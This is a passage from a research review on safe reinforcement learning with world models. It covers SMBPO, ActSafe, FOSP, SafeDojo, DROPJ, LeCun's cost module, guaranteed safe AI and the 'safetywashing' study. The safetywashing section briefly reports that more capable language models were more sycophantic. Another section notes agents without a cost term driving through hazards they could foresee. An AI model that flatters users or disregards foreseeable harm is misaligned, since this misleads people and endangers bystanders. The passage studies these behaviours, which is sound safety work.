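| 10 | 26% |
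| 50 | 5.8% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Huang and colleagues trained each agent five times, which gives 50 test episodes per task, ten for each of the five resulting agents. Pooling the results can hide one bad agent among four good ones. An agent that has a violation in 25% of its episodes still has a 6% chance of completing all ten without one.

More testing is easy in a simulator. At 1,000 steps each, 3,000 episodes take 3 million steps, fewer than the 5 million SPOWL used for training. That much testing may be impossible on a physical robot, which is one reason to look for methods with a proof of safety.

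### SMBPO: seeing the point of no return

A car heading for a pedestrian too fast to stop hasn't hit anyone yet, but no action can prevent the collision. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (Thomas, Luo and Ma, 2022) calls such a state irrecoverable. In the paper's method, safe model-based policy optimization (SMBPO), an engineer specifies which states are unsafe, such as collisions, and the agent uses a learned model to avoid the irrecoverable states that lead to them.

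When an engineer specifies what counts as unsafe, the agent needs less experience of danger. The model still has to learn how the car brakes, but it can do that on an empty road, and the engineer specifies that hitting a pedestrian is unsafe. SafeDreamer's cost head, by contrast, has to learn what counts as unsafe from examples.

Thomas and colleagues' method depends on the assumption that every irrecoverable state leads to a violation within some number of steps, H\*, whatever the agent does. For the car, H\* is roughly the time it takes to stop. They then change the reward so that an agent that enters an unsafe state stays there forever and receives a reward of −C at every step.

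They calculate how large C must be. Suppose the ordinary reward per step always lies between r_min and r_max. An action that leads to a violation can earn at most r_max for H\* steps and then −C forever. A safe action can be followed by other safe actions, so it is worth at least r_min forever. With a discount factor γ, the safe action always has the higher value if

C > (r_max − r_min) / γ^H\* − r_max.

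For rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.99, C must exceed 0.11 when H\* is 10, 1.7 when it is 100 and 151 when it is 500. A small penalty is enough for danger within ten steps because the penalty never ends. The formula answers Ray and colleagues' objection that nobody can choose the right penalty in advance, but only when the environment is deterministic and a single violation counts as permanent failure.

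The argument so far assumes that the agent can calculate the true value of each action. Thomas and colleagues require a learned model to be calibrated, meaning that the set of next states it predicts always contains the true one. The agent judges each action by the worst state in its set. They prove that if at least one action, judged this way, is worth at least as much as receiving r_min forever, the action the agent chooses is safe.

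This condition is hard to meet in unfamiliar states, where the set must be large to be sure of containing the true outcome, and the worst outcome in it may well be a disaster. There may then be no action that meets the condition, in which case the theorem does not apply. Thomas and colleagues find it plausible that suitable actions exist in states the agent has already visited, so the proof is least useful in unfamiliar states, where exploration is most dangerous.

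The tested version of SMBPO also departs from the theory, so the guarantee doesn't cover it. It trains several networks, predicts ten steps ahead with a randomly chosen network at each step, and averages over their predictions instead of taking the worst. Thomas and colleagues found that averaging worked better, probably because assuming the worst case made the agent too cautious to explore. The agent also collects its first data with a random policy.

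The tests of SMBPO used four simulated bodies: a one-legged hopper, a two-legged runner called the half-cheetah, a four-legged ant and a humanoid. A violation meant falling over or, for the half-cheetah, touching the ground with its head. SMBPO earned rewards similar to or higher than those of model-free safe agents with "a fraction of the violations", though the paper gives the counts only in charts. Setting C to zero led to more violations. Raising C reduced violations further but slowed the growth of reward.

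These results support the idea that looking a short way ahead prevents many accidents. They are weaker evidence for obstacle courses like PointGoal2, because the task here was running, which already requires the robot to avoid falling.

### ActSafe: expanding from a safe start

*ActSafe* (As, Sukhija and colleagues, 2024) requires every policy used during learning to keep its expected episode cost within the limit. The agent starts with at least one policy already known to be safe, perhaps from a simulator or recorded demonstrations. The researchers consider this assumption crucial because ensuring safety is unrealistic without any prior knowledge of the system.

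From there, ActSafe expands a set of safe policies. It keeps a collection of models that are consistent with the data and admits a new policy π if some policy π′ already in the set satisfies

P(π′) + D(π, π′) ≤ b.

Here P(π′) is the highest expected cost that any of the models predicts for π′, D(π, π′) is an upper bound on how much cost changing from π′ to π could add, and b is the cost limit. Suppose b is 25, the highest predicted cost for a slow policy is 22, and driving slightly faster could add up to 6. The total of 28 exceeds the limit, so the faster policy is not allowed. If more data lowers the highest predicted cost for the slow policy to 18, the total becomes 24 and the faster policy is allowed.

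The agent can therefore make progress by reducing its uncertainty. In the first stage of training, ActSafe ignores the task reward and chooses the safe policy that visits the states where the model is least certain. It pursues reward only in the second stage. An agent that pursued reward from the start might never collect the data it needs to show that a better policy is safe.

As and colleagues prove that, with high probability, no policy used in training has an expected cost above the limit, though single episodes may still exceed it. The proof assumes that the model's error ranges are correct and that small changes in state or action cause only small changes in movement and cost. Safety Gym violates the second assumption because its costs jump from 0 to 1 at the edge of a marked area. As and colleagues also prove that the agent eventually finds a nearly optimal policy among those it can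 safely reach, but the number of episodes this requires grows at least with the sixth power of episode length, a factor of 10¹⁸ for 1,000-step episodes.

The exception is a limit of zero, which practically every episode has to meet. As and colleagues tested this limit with a simulated pendulum that incurred a cost whenever it swung too fast. The model was a Gaussian process, a statistical method that attaches an error range to each prediction. Over ten episodes of exploration, a version of ActSafe without pessimism and an exploration method that ignored safety both broke the constraint. ActSafe itself incurred no cost, but it ended with a lower reward than either.

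### ActSafe with camera images

Gaussian processes are hard to scale to images, so the camera version of ActSafe uses an ensemble of recurrent world models like those in the Dreamer agents. It increases the predicted cost of each step by a penalty for disagreement between the models. The proof no longer applies because As and colleagues set the size of this penalty by hand.

The agent uses a logarithmic barrier instead of a Lagrange multiplier. The barrier adds a term proportional to ln(b − C) to the objective, where C is now the policy's predicted cost. With b = 25, the logarithm is 1.6 at a cost of 20 and −2.3 at 24.9, and it approaches minus infinity as the cost nears the limit, so the optimiser keeps the predicted cost below it. When As and colleagues replaced the barrier with the augmented Lagrangian from LAMBDA, the agent failed to stay within the limit throughout training. SafeDreamer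 and SPOWL also train their policies with an augmented Lagrangian.

The barrier works only if the policy starts on the safe side, which a newly initialised network is not guaranteed to do. As and colleagues therefore allow 200,000 warm-up steps in which the agent collects data without any penalty for safety violations. They compare this to practice under supervision. The warm-up is only 4% of the 5 million training steps, but at TD-MPC2's cost rate on PointGoal1 it would produce about 10,300 units of cost.

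After the warm-up, ActSafe had significantly fewer violations than LAMBDA, CPO and BSRP-Lag, the version of SafeDreamer with a trained policy, on all the Safety Gym tasks in the main comparison. It earned slightly less reward than LAMBDA. BSRP-Lag generally did worse than ActSafe and LAMBDA on reward and safety, which contradicts SafeDreamer's own comparison with LAMBDA. However, the test doesn't show how SafeDreamer performs with its own settings, because As and colleagues used a cost limit of 25 and gave every agent the same number of updates per environment step.

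The limit of 25 per episode also makes "safe" a weaker claim here. An agent that incurred exactly 25 units of cost in each of the 4,800 episodes after the warm-up would collect 120,000 units, nearly twice SPOWL's total on PointGoal1. The actual total for ActSafe, whose costs As and colleagues show in charts, may be much lower. But an agent that stays within a loose limit throughout training can commit more violations than one that exceeds a strict limit early on.

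In another experiment, 300,000 steps in a simulator replaced the warm-up. The robot's motor gearing and the floor's resistance were then changed to imitate a move to the real world. Without the barrier and the pessimism, the agent did not always stay safe after the change. Pessimism sometimes reduced the agent's reward.

### FOSP: learning from recorded violations

An agent can also learn about danger from other agents' recorded violations. *FOSP* (Cao, Xin and colleagues, 2024) extends SafeDreamer so that it trains on recordings before it continues training in the environment. The recordings contain 600 episodes per task, 200 each from an unsafe policy, a safe one and a random one. The violations in them did happen, but the new agent doesn't have to repeat them to learn from them.

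An agent trained on recordings may overrate actions that nobody tried, because the recordings contain no outcomes to correct its estimates. FOSP counters this with a separate value network, designed to keep untried actions from inflating its estimates. FOSP also estimates u, the probability that the policy will avoid any violation from the current state onward. Training favours actions that earn more reward than usual when u is high, and actions that lead to less cost than usual when u is low.

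When FOSP begins to act, it freezes the policy it learned from the recordings and trains a new one beside it. Both propose an action at every step, and the agent picks between them at random, favoring the one with the higher score. The score is the estimated future reward minus the estimated future cost, each divided by its largest possible value. If the scores are 0.6 and 0.5 and the setting that controls randomness is 0.1, the agent picks the better action 73% of the time. The frozen policy makes early exploration steadier, but the agent can still pick a dangerous action that the new policy proposes.

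Cao and colleagues tested FOSP on five image tasks and gave SafeDreamer the same recordings. Each cell shows reward and episode cost.

| Task | FOSP, recordings only | FOSP, after 500,000 further steps | SafeDreamer, recordings only | SafeDreamer, after 500,000 further steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | 18.7 / 1.4 | 21.5 / 0.2 | 12.7 / 1.5 | 19.2 / 0.02 |
| PointButton1 | 14.7 / 9.5 | 18.1 / 2.1 | 8.9 / 10.2 | 10.7 / 4.5 |
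| PointPush1 | 4.0 / 18.1 | 13.2 / 0.1 | 1.3 / 17.8 | 10.3 / 0.12 |
| PointGoal2 | 8.1 / 7.5 | 13.5 / 0.23 | 3.6 / 8.6 | 12.7 / 0.3 |
| CarGoal2 | 10.1 / 1.6 | 14.5 / 0.07 | 6.9 / 0.7 | 9.8 / 0.09 |

Training on recordings alone gave costs below 2 on PointGoal1 and CarGoal2, but FOSP's costs on the other tasks were between 7.5 and 18.1. On those tasks, the agent had to commit more violations itself before it became safe. SafeDreamer's costs were close to FOSP's at both stages, except on PointButton1, so FOSP's additions mainly raised reward. Cao and colleagues also trained SafeDreamer's planner without recordings, and it finished with costs below 2 on every task except PointButton1. This result is a rare outside confirmation that agents learning from images can reach near-zero final cost.

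The mix of safe and unsafe recordings mattered too. With mostly safe recordings, the agent earned high rewards but often violated the constraints, while with mostly unsafe ones it became too cautious to explore. Cao and colleagues explain that a model trained on unbalanced data predicts costs poorly. An agent that has to learn what is dangerous from recordings will therefore learn safety poorly if all of them show safe behaviour.

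FOSP was also tested on a real robot arm that had to reach a target without hitting obstacles. The test scenes contained obstacles and targets that were not in the recordings. The table shows the range over three tasks, with 20 tests for each.

| Stage | Reached the target | Hit an obstacle |
|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 20–40% | 50–60% |
| During further training | 35–45% | 40–45% |
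| After further training | 50–65% | 20–30% |

The arm improved after only 40 updates to its networks, but it still hit an obstacle in at least a fifth of the final tests. The samples are small, so four collisions in 20 tests are compatible with a true collision rate from about 6% to 44%.

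## Whether better prediction makes an agent more careful

The robot arm that Cao and colleagues trained hit fewer obstacles after further training, and it also reached its target more often. Results like this invite a general argument:

1. Agents cause accidents because they fail to foresee the harm their actions will do.
2. An agent with a better world model foresees more harm.
3. Therefore, an agent with a better world model causes fewer accidents.

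If the argument is sound, research that makes agents more capable also protects against accidents. Huang and colleagues make a similar claim, that a world model is more likely to improve safety if it accurately predicts safety-related states. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024), a study of what AI safety tests measure, also says that more capable systems are "less likely to cause random accidents", though they could do more harm if people misused them.

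The argument that better prediction makes an agent more careful is incomplete, because an agent can foresee harm and go ahead anyway. The argument must also assume that the agent tries to avoid the harm it foresees.

### Accidents that better foresight would not prevent

Some accidents come from bad predictions, and a more accurate model would prevent them. The teleporting car in Seo and colleagues' world model is one such prediction.

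Poor prediction doesn't cause every accident. MPC:sim struggled to stay safe among moving obstacles even though it planned in the true simulator. The self-driving car in OpenAI's example can foresee a collision and still accept the penalty. Better prediction would only help that car calculate more precisely how much it gains by driving recklessly.

### What a better model predicts better

Whether a better model predicts more harm depends on which of its predictions have improved. Wang and colleagues argue that predictive accuracy alone cannot establish safety, and they distinguish a model sufficient for a task from one sufficient for safety. Two situations can be equivalent for predicting reward and still differ in a fact that determines which action is safe.

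Suppose two corridors of equal length lead to a goal, and a marked area covers the floor of one of them. A model that predicts only reward can represent the corridors identically without making any errors. A larger network or more training would not change this, because the training loss does not depend on the difference.

The likely omissions vary with the type of model. Wang and colleagues warn that models built around reward, such as TD-MPC2, may leave out facts that matter for safety. Models that generate video can produce realistic-looking scenes with incorrect physics, while models that track objects may miss rare or hidden ones. Wang and colleagues also note that longer predictions and richer scenes do not in themselves show that world models have become safer.

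The premise that better prediction makes an agent more careful is much more plausible if the model also learns to predict cost. In ablation experiments on SafeDreamer, cost fell more when the model could represent more of the scene, which is some evidence for this.

### The price of safety and the learning shortfall

Even when an agent predicts cost and tries to avoid it, better prediction can recover only part of the reward the agent gives up. Suppose a robot has 100 steps and earns a reward of 1 for every goal it reaches. The direct route crosses a hazard and takes 10 steps, so the robot can reach 10 goals. A safe detour takes 11 steps, so it can reach 9. A robot with a poor model doesn't know exactly where the hazard ends, so it keeps a wide margin, takes 20 steps per trip and reaches only 5. A better model could recover up to 4 of the 5 lost goals, but the robot can't reach the tenth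 without crossing the hazard.

Let V(b) again be the best reward that any policy can achieve with a cost limit of b, and let R be the reward the agent earns. V(∞) is the best reward with no limit at all. The agent's total loss then has two parts:

V(∞) − R = [V(∞) − V(b)] + [V(b) − R].

The first bracket is the loss from the safety limit, which depends only on the task. The second is the learning shortfall, which a better agent can reduce. With a limit of zero, the robot with the poor model loses 10 − 5 = 5 goals, one to the safety limit and four to the learning shortfall. An accurate model would let the robot reach 9 goals instead of 5 without ever touching the hazard.

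Now suppose the shortest safe route takes 25 steps. Even with a perfectly accurate model, the agent can then safely reach at most 4 goals, 6 fewer than it could reach by ignoring safety. Only a change to the task itself, such as a faster robot or a different floor plan, would reduce that difference.

An agent's results put an upper bound on how much reward must be given up for safety. On PointGoal1, SPOWL kept 98% of TD-MPC2's reward, so an agent can match SPOWL's cost while giving up no more than 2% of that reward. On PointButton1, SPOWL kept only 30%, so the necessary loss is at most 70% and could be much smaller.

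Better prediction helps an agent stay within its cost limit, but the limit determines how careful the agent has to be. If the limit is above zero, better prediction can even increase cost. Suppose crossing the hazard takes 10 steps and adds 2 to the cost, the detour takes 25 steps, and the limit is 4. A robot with an accurate model can cross twice and take the detour three times, reaching 5 goals in 95 steps at a cost of 4. A robot too unsure of its predictions to risk a crossing has a cost of zero. Four of the well-trained agents in the CRAX benchmark behaved much like the first robot, finishing the easiest Goal task with costs within 0.2 of their limit of 25.

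### Ability and reason to avoid harm

A world model can give an agent the ability to avoid harm, while the cost term in its objective gives it a reason to. The two are easy to tell apart in the Lagrangian objective,

J(π) − λ(C(π) − b).

Better prediction makes the agent's estimates of J and C more accurate, but C affects its behavior only if the multiplier λ is above zero. With λ at zero, SafeDreamer would optimize only for reward, as DreamerV3 does, even if its cost head were perfect.

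Comparing SPOWL with TD-MPC2 comes closest to testing this difference, because they share the same kind of world model and only SPOWL has a cost term. Of the seven agents Latyshev and colleagues compared, TD-MPC2 earned the most reward and had the highest cost on every task.

Their results also show whether TD-MPC2 became more careful as it learned. The table shows how far each agent's final episode cost was above or below its average cost per 1,000 training steps.

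| Task | TD-MPC2 (no cost term) | SPOWL (cost term) |
|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | +2% | −89% |
| PointPush1 | −3% | −83% |
| CarGoal1 | −9% | −91% |
| DoggoGoal1 | +10% | −99% |
| AntGoal1 | +4% | −93% |
| PointGoal2 | +9% | −83% |
| PointButton1 | −15% | −80% |

Both agents learned to do these tasks, but only SPOWL became much safer. TD-MPC2's final cost stayed within 15% of its training average and was slightly above it on four tasks. These figures are rough because the training average includes an early period when the robots could barely move, and Ant episodes can end before 1,000 steps.

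TD-MPC2 never learned to predict cost, so a defender of the original argument could still attribute its accidents to a failure to foresee harm. Comparing it with SPOWL doesn't rule this out, because SPOWL both predicts cost and acts on the predictions. DreamerV3 is harder for the defender to explain, because it learns to reconstruct camera images, including visible hazards, and still drove through them. But it could represent a marked area without predicting that entering it counts as a violation. A cleaner test would train an agent to predict cost accurately but ignore those predictions when choosing actions. The agent would almost certainly still enter hazards, because nothing in its objective would reward it for avoiding them.

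### Harms that also ruin the task

An agent needs no cost term to avoid a harm that would also ruin its task. Bridge building is a similar case. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) reports that about a quarter of the bridges built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, and that a deeper theoretical understanding later reduced the failure rate to less than 0.4% per decade. Better prediction was enough because the engineers already wanted their bridges to stand. Similarly, the running robots in the tests by Thomas and colleagues had to avoid falling over to keep running.

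For reward alone to make an agent careful, the harm must cost it more expected reward than avoiding the harm does. Suppose the robot in the route example has a probability p of wrecking itself on each direct trip before it reaches the goal, and a wreck ends the run. If it always takes the direct route, the expected number of goals in 100 steps is

(1 − p) + (1 − p)² + … + (1 − p)¹⁰.

A robot that accurately predicts the risk of its own destruction may still choose to take it. Let p be the chance that a direct trip wrecks the robot. If the detour takes 11 steps, which allows 9 goals, always taking the direct route has the higher expected reward as long as p is below about 1.9%. If the detour takes 25 steps, which allows only 4 goals, that limit rises to about 17.6%. At p = 17%, always taking the direct route would wreck the robot in 84% of runs, but it would still reach an average of 4.1 goals,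 compared with 4 from the detour. A robot that mixed the routes would accept even greater danger. After three 25-step detours it has 25 steps left, enough for one more detour or two direct trips, and the direct trips have the higher expected reward for any p below 38%.

The robot is more cautious when its future is longer, because it has more to lose from a wreck. If the run lasts 1,000 steps, the threshold for the 11-step detour falls from 1.9% to about 0.2%.

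More accurate prediction can also make such a robot less careful. If the true risk is 1% per trip but its model predicts 5%, the robot takes the 11-step detour in a 100-step run, whereas with a correct model it takes the dangerous route.

None of this helps when the harm doesn't affect the agent's reward, as with the marked areas in Safety-Gymnasium.

### LeCun's built-in costs

In 2022, Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, proposed an architecture that combines a world model with a fixed reason to avoid harm. Huang and colleagues cite it as a forerunner of SafeDreamer.

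Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) describes six modules:

- A perception module estimates the current state of the world.
- A world model predicts how that state could change.
- A cost module turns states into a single number, the agent's "level of discomfort".
- An actor searches for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost and carries out the first one.
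- A short-term memory keeps track of states and their costs.
- A configurator adjusts the other modules to the task.

The cost module has two parts. The intrinsic cost measures immediate discomfort, such as damage to the agent or a violation of a coded rule, and training cannot change it. The other part, a trainable critic, predicts future intrinsic cost. In a talk slide, LeCun (2022) calls the critic "equivalent to a critic in RL" (reinforcement learning). It has the same function as SafeDreamer's cost critic.

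LeCun does not assume that good prediction makes an agent careful. He writes in his 2022 paper that the intrinsic cost must be immutable to prevent "uncontrolled drift towards bad behaviors", a passage quoted in the critique *LeCun's "A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence" has an unsolved technical alignment problem*. If an agent could change what it counts as discomfort, it could reduce its cost by no longer counting collisions. The critique argues that the architecture can produce controllable systems only if researchers solve a hard technical problem involving the intrinsic cost.

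If a fixed intrinsic cost takes the model's latent state as its input, further training can change what that state represents, and the same formula then measures something else. SafeDreamer avoids this by training its cost head together with the rest of the model, so the cost head is not immutable.

Ray and colleagues' objection to fixed penalties also applies to adding all discomfort into one number. If breaking a rule adds 5 to the cost and obeying it adds 6 through energy use, the agent breaks the rule. More recent slides by LeCun (2026) describe a search for actions that accomplish a task "subject to safety guardrails". This avoids the problem because it is closer to a constrained problem, in which lower costs elsewhere cannot offset a violation.

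LeCun chairs AMI Labs, a company that builds world models. In a talk reported in Observer's *How Yann LeCun's Startup Challenges the Logic Behind Today's A.I. Race* (2026), he described the goal as more intelligent systems that can "anticipate the outcome of their own actions". In his slides, LeCun (2024) calls for systems that are controllable and safe "by design, not by fine-tuning", and AMI Labs lists controllability and safety among its aims.

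LeCun applies the same view to recent security incidents involving AI agents. In a speech in Seoul in October, he said that the incidents mainly exposed flaws in existing safeguards and that better architecture and safety engineering can control the risk, according to 金融界's Chinese report *图灵奖得主杨立昆：AI下一阶段突破将来自世界模型* (2026). SafeDreamer and SPOWL offer some support for his general approach, since both combine a learned model with a designer-defined cost, but only for simple hazards in simulation.

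Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longtime critic of LeCun, doubts that this kind of world model will be good enough. In *Marcus weighs in (mostly) for LeCun*, he argues that a world model needs explicit, structured knowledge of things like space, causality and objects, and that LeCun's version is another opaque neural network. If he is right, engineers will find it hard to check whether such a model leaves out hazards before the agent acts on it.

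### Guarantees that depend on a world model

Dalrymple and colleagues propose "guaranteed safe AI", a family of approaches with three components. A world model that people can check describes how the AI system affects its surroundings. A safety specification states mathematically which effects are acceptable, so the specification defines what counts as harm, not the world model. A verifier produces a proof or a bound on the probability of failure. On PointGoal1, for example, the specification could forbid entering a marked area, and the verifier would have to show that the robot enters it in fewer than 1% of episodes.

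"Towards Guaranteed Safe AI" ranks world models from Level 0, which is no model at all, to Level 5, which needs none because the specification has to hold in every possible world. Level 1 is a trained black-box simulator, which presumably describes the world models in SafeDreamer and SPOWL. Level 3 requires models of cause and effect that human experts have fully audited. The paper ranks specifications on a separate scale from 0 to 7. Safety-Gymnasium's cost rules fit Level 3 of that scale, which covers hand-written rules for limited safety properties. Neither agent has a verifier. SafeDreamer's planner tests a sample of action sequences against its own predictions, which proves nothing about the sequences outside that sample.

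In this framework, better prediction strengthens the guarantee directly. Suppose a policy provably satisfies the specification in the model for n steps, and the probability that the model is wrong is at most ε per step. Dalrymple and colleagues point out that the policy should then be safe in the real world with a probability of at least

(1 − ε)ⁿ.

With ε = 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is 98.5% over a 15-step plan but only 37% over a 1,000-step episode. To guarantee 99% over the whole episode, ε would have to be about 0.00001, a hundred times smaller.

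Better prediction can also recover reward under the same safety guarantee. Dalrymple and colleagues suggest that, because people are hard to predict, a model can represent them by a set of possible behaviours, all of which the verifier must check. The same approach would work for a gremlin. If the model allows it to turn in any direction at any moment, only a wide detour passes the check. If the model can rule out sharp turns, a shorter route may also pass, which would reduce the learning shortfall.

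Critics could object that the world is too complex to model accurately enough. Dalrymple and colleagues give three answers:

- The model can include its own uncertainty, so a less reliable model gives a weaker guarantee and not a false one.
- An AI system could pose a serious danger only if it could carry out complicated plans reliably, which suggests that sufficiently accurate world models are possible.
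- Every safety strategy relies on assumptions about the world, and a world model makes them explicit.

The answer about dangerous systems is the least convincing. A system that plans well needs a model good enough for its task, but that model may leave out facts about safety, and humans may be unable to audit it. TD-MPC2, for example, plans well without predicting cost. The answer about shared assumptions is fair, but it doesn't show that anyone can build a model good enough for a useful guarantee.

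*Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) presents a vision for future agents, intended to narrow the gap between learned models and models that people can verify. An agent would build a symbolic abstraction of its environment alongside its predictive model, and a verifier would work on the abstraction. The paper cites earlier work in which researchers measured how much error such an abstraction introduces.

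### Whether safety tests only measure capability

Ren and colleagues ask how much of the apparent progress in AI safety is a by-product of greater capability. They use the term "safetywashing" for presenting capability gains as safety advances. Their evidence comes from language models, but their method and main distinction also apply to agents with world models.

Each of 26 chat models received a capability score based on its results on 12 tests, including mathematics and general knowledge. The score was the single combination of results that best separated the models, and it explained about 71% of the variation in their results. For each safety test, a correlation measured how closely the ranking of models by capability matched their ranking on that test. A correlation of 100% means the two rankings are identical, and a negative value means that more capable models tend to do worse on that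 safety test.

| Test | What a safer score means | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Less harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text games | −49.9% |
| Sycophancy | Repeats the user's preferred answer less often | −66.8% |

More capable models scored higher on knowledge of ethics, but they were also more likely to tell users what they wanted to hear. Ren and colleagues tentatively explain this by distinguishing knowledge from propensity (what a model tends to do). This closely resembles the distinction between being able to avoid harm and having a reason to. The researchers warn against relying on their distinction without measurement. Correlations across models from different developers don't show why the scores differ.

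Agents on Safety-Gymnasium can be compared in a similar way, by ranking them on reward as a rough measure of capability and on low cost as a measure of safety. Among the six agents with a cost term in the tests by Latyshev and colleagues, the correlation between the two rankings is about 83% on PointPush1 and 84% on PointGoal2, close to zero on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1, and −49% on PointButton1. Adding TD-MPC2, which ranks first on reward and last on safety, lowers the correlation on all five tasks, to 14% on PointPush1 and PointGoal2 and to between −43% and −68% on the others. So few agents, with different cost limits, give only a rough picture, but low cost on this benchmark is clearly not just a sign of capability.

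Ren and colleagues' concern applies more strongly to comparisons between safe agents. Part of SafeDreamer's advantage over LAMBDA, for example, comes from its newer version of Dreamer, which Ren and colleagues would count as a gain in capability rather than safety. People near the robot benefit from fewer collisions either way. The distinction matters to funders because developers would probably have improved Dreamer without any interest in safety. To measure what a safety method adds, researchers have to test the same world model with and without it.

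## Agents without a hand-written cost function

Safety-Gymnasium gives the agent a correct cost at every step because the simulator tracks the position of every vase and gremlin. SafeDreamer still has to learn to predict this cost, but it learns from correct labels, and researchers score it with the same signal. A robot in a kitchen has only its sensors, so if it knocks over a glass, no cost is recorded unless someone has built a detector for broken glass.

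When the cost has to be learned, wrong labels give the agent a wrong goal, and more training makes it better at pursuing that goal. Wrong labels also stop some safeguards from working. OSRP-Lag's multiplier responds to real collisions, but if a learned model is used to detect collisions, the multiplier doesn't respond to any that the model fails to detect. Researchers have tried learning the cost from simulator records, a person's answers and a vision-language model's judgements.

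### SafeDojo: collision labels from a simulator

*SafeDojo* (2026) trains a vision-language-action model, a large network that turns a camera image and a written instruction, such as "put the bowl on the plate", into movements of a robot arm. Training takes place inside a video model that generates the images the camera would record:

1. The policy attempts the same task 16 times in the video model, in blocks of eight arm movements.
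2. A success classifier scores every generated image, and the average score is the attempt's reward, r.
3. Before each block, a safety head estimates the probability of touching an obstacle at each of the eight movements. The average of the 16 highest probabilities in the attempt is its cost, c.
4. Training reinforces attempts according to

A = (r − mean r) / sd r − η (c − mean c) / sd c,

where the means and standard deviations (sd) cover the 16 attempts. The Lagrange multiplier η enforces a limit of 0.2 on the average cost.

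The limit of 0.2 is not close to zero. An attempt with three certain contacts and no other risk has a cost of 3/16 ≈ 0.19 and meets the limit, although a single contact counts as a failure in the tests.

SafeDojo still depends on a simulator's cost signal. Its safety head learned from 1,500 simulated runs for each group of tasks, half of them with collisions, using labels from the simulator's contact records. SafeDojo avoids collecting further collisions while the policy trains, or any collisions on a real robot. The real-robot data consisted of only 50 collision-free demonstrations per task.

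The tests used SafeLIBERO, a set of simulated tasks with obstacles near the object to be moved. The table compares four agents built on the same starting policy. The last two columns follow from the published scores.

| Agent | World model | Safety term | Task success | Success without collision | Share of successes without collision | Episodes without collision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting policy | No | No | 52% | 39% | 75% | 64% |
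| WMPO | Yes | No | 61% | 45% | 74% | 64% |
| SafeVLA | No | Yes | 54% | 45% | 83% | 71% |
| SafeDojo | Yes | Yes | 65% | 53% | 83% | 73% |

WMPO, which trained in a world model without a safety term, completed more tasks than the starting policy, but the share of its successes that were free of collisions did not rise. The two agents with a safety term, one with a world model and one without, both raised that share to 83%. The agents also differ in other ways, and the pattern is weaker on obstacle layouts absent from training, where WoVR, another world-model agent without a safety term, reached 88%. Even so, the results are consistent with a distinction between being able to avoid harm and having a reason to avoid it.

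SafeDojo still hit something in 27% of episodes, so its cost is far from zero. It did better on a real arm, where each agent had only ten trials per task. SafeDojo completed 70% of its 50 trials without touching the obstacle, compared with 36% for SafeVLA. WoVR completed 66% of its trials, but only 22% without contact.

### How SafeDojo's cost errors show

*SafeDojo* tests the safety head directly, which the SafeDreamer and SPOWL experiments did not do. The head assigns a higher risk to a step with contact than to a step without it 91% to 97% of the time, depending on the group of tasks. It could rank steps this well even if all its probabilities were too low.

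On one task, the average predicted cost ended at 0.10, half the limit, yet the arm touched an obstacle in 28% of test episodes. The two figures measure different things, but an agent can evidently keep its predicted cost under the limit and still collide often. The head was least accurate on long tasks with two objects to move. On those tasks, SafeDojo avoided collisions in 75.5% of episodes, the same as the starting policy. On unfamiliar layouts, the share of episodes without a collision rose only from 71% to 74%.

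Small errors in predicted cost can also affect training when there is no danger. If all 16 attempts are safe, the differences between their predicted costs are mostly noise. Dividing by the standard deviation makes these differences as large as real ones, so the policy learns arbitrary preferences among harmless movements.

The multiplier cannot correct much of this, because it changes slowly and training lasts only 20 to 100 updates. The results therefore depend heavily on its starting value. On one task, the rate of success without collision was 38% with a starting value of 0.1, 58% with 0.2 and 26% with 0.6. Choosing this value is close to hand-picking a penalty, which the constrained problem was meant to replace.

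### DROPJ: asking a person what is safe

Kazantzidis, Norman and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe Agent Behaviour from Human Preferences and Justifications via World Models*, trained an agent called DROPJ to play a car-racing game without giving it the game's reward or any cost. It learned from a person's answers instead:

1. The researchers recorded 600 episodes of the game, in which they mostly drove carefully but sometimes took unsafe actions. They trained a world model on the recordings.
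2. A person drove inside the world model for ten episodes, about five minutes in all, and left the road on purpose from time to time.
3. The person watched pairs of short clips from these imagined drives and judged whether each clip was safe. If both were, the person also chose the better one. The best version used 500 pairs and took about 66 minutes of answering.
4. A reward model learned from the answers, and the agent used it together with the world model to plan its driving.

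The reward model assigns total rewards R₁ and R₂ to the two clips and predicts that the person will prefer the first with probability

p = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

Training moves p towards a label μ. The label is 1 if only the first clip is safe, 0.75 if both are safe and the person prefers the first, and 0.5 if both are unsafe or equally good. The prediction matches the label when

R₁ − R₂ = ln(μ / (1 − μ)).

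For two safe clips, the reward gap settles at ln 3 ≈ 1.1. When only one clip is safe, μ is 1 and no finite gap is large enough. Training therefore keeps pushing the rewards apart, which makes safety outweigh speed in the reward model.

The labels don't show how bad a violation is, because a pair of unsafe clips always gets 0.5. A car that briefly touches the grass and one that drives through it for the whole clip count as equally bad. DROPJ also combines safety and speed into one number, with no separate cost limit, so a long enough stretch of fast driving could still outweigh a trip across the grass.

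DROPJ spent significantly less time on the grass than the two versions trained on preferences without the safety questions, but earned significantly less reward than the better of them. When a second person answered the questions, the agent stayed off the grass in all ten test drives and earned a reward of 2,086. A model-free agent trained on the game's true reward earned about 2,800 but spent roughly 50,000 steps on the grass during training. Kazantzidis and colleagues describe DROPJ's training as completely safe because it takes place in the world model, though the recordings used to train that model include some real unsafe driving.

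### Wrong answers and changed colours

Kazantzidis and colleagues tested how mistakes in the person's answers affect DROPJ. When they changed 60% of the answers about pairs in which both clips were safe, the agent still stayed almost entirely off the grass. Mistakes about pairs with an unsafe clip did far more damage. The agent tolerated errors in up to 10% of those answers but failed above 15%.

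Real mistakes of this kind may be rare. Two people were given the same 600 questions, and they disagreed on only 2% of those that involved an unsafe clip and that both answered. But at least one of them skipped 35% of the questions, usually because the world model had generated a garbled image or the case was debatable. The reward model therefore has little training data on borderline cases, where planning most depends on an accurate boundary between safe and unsafe.

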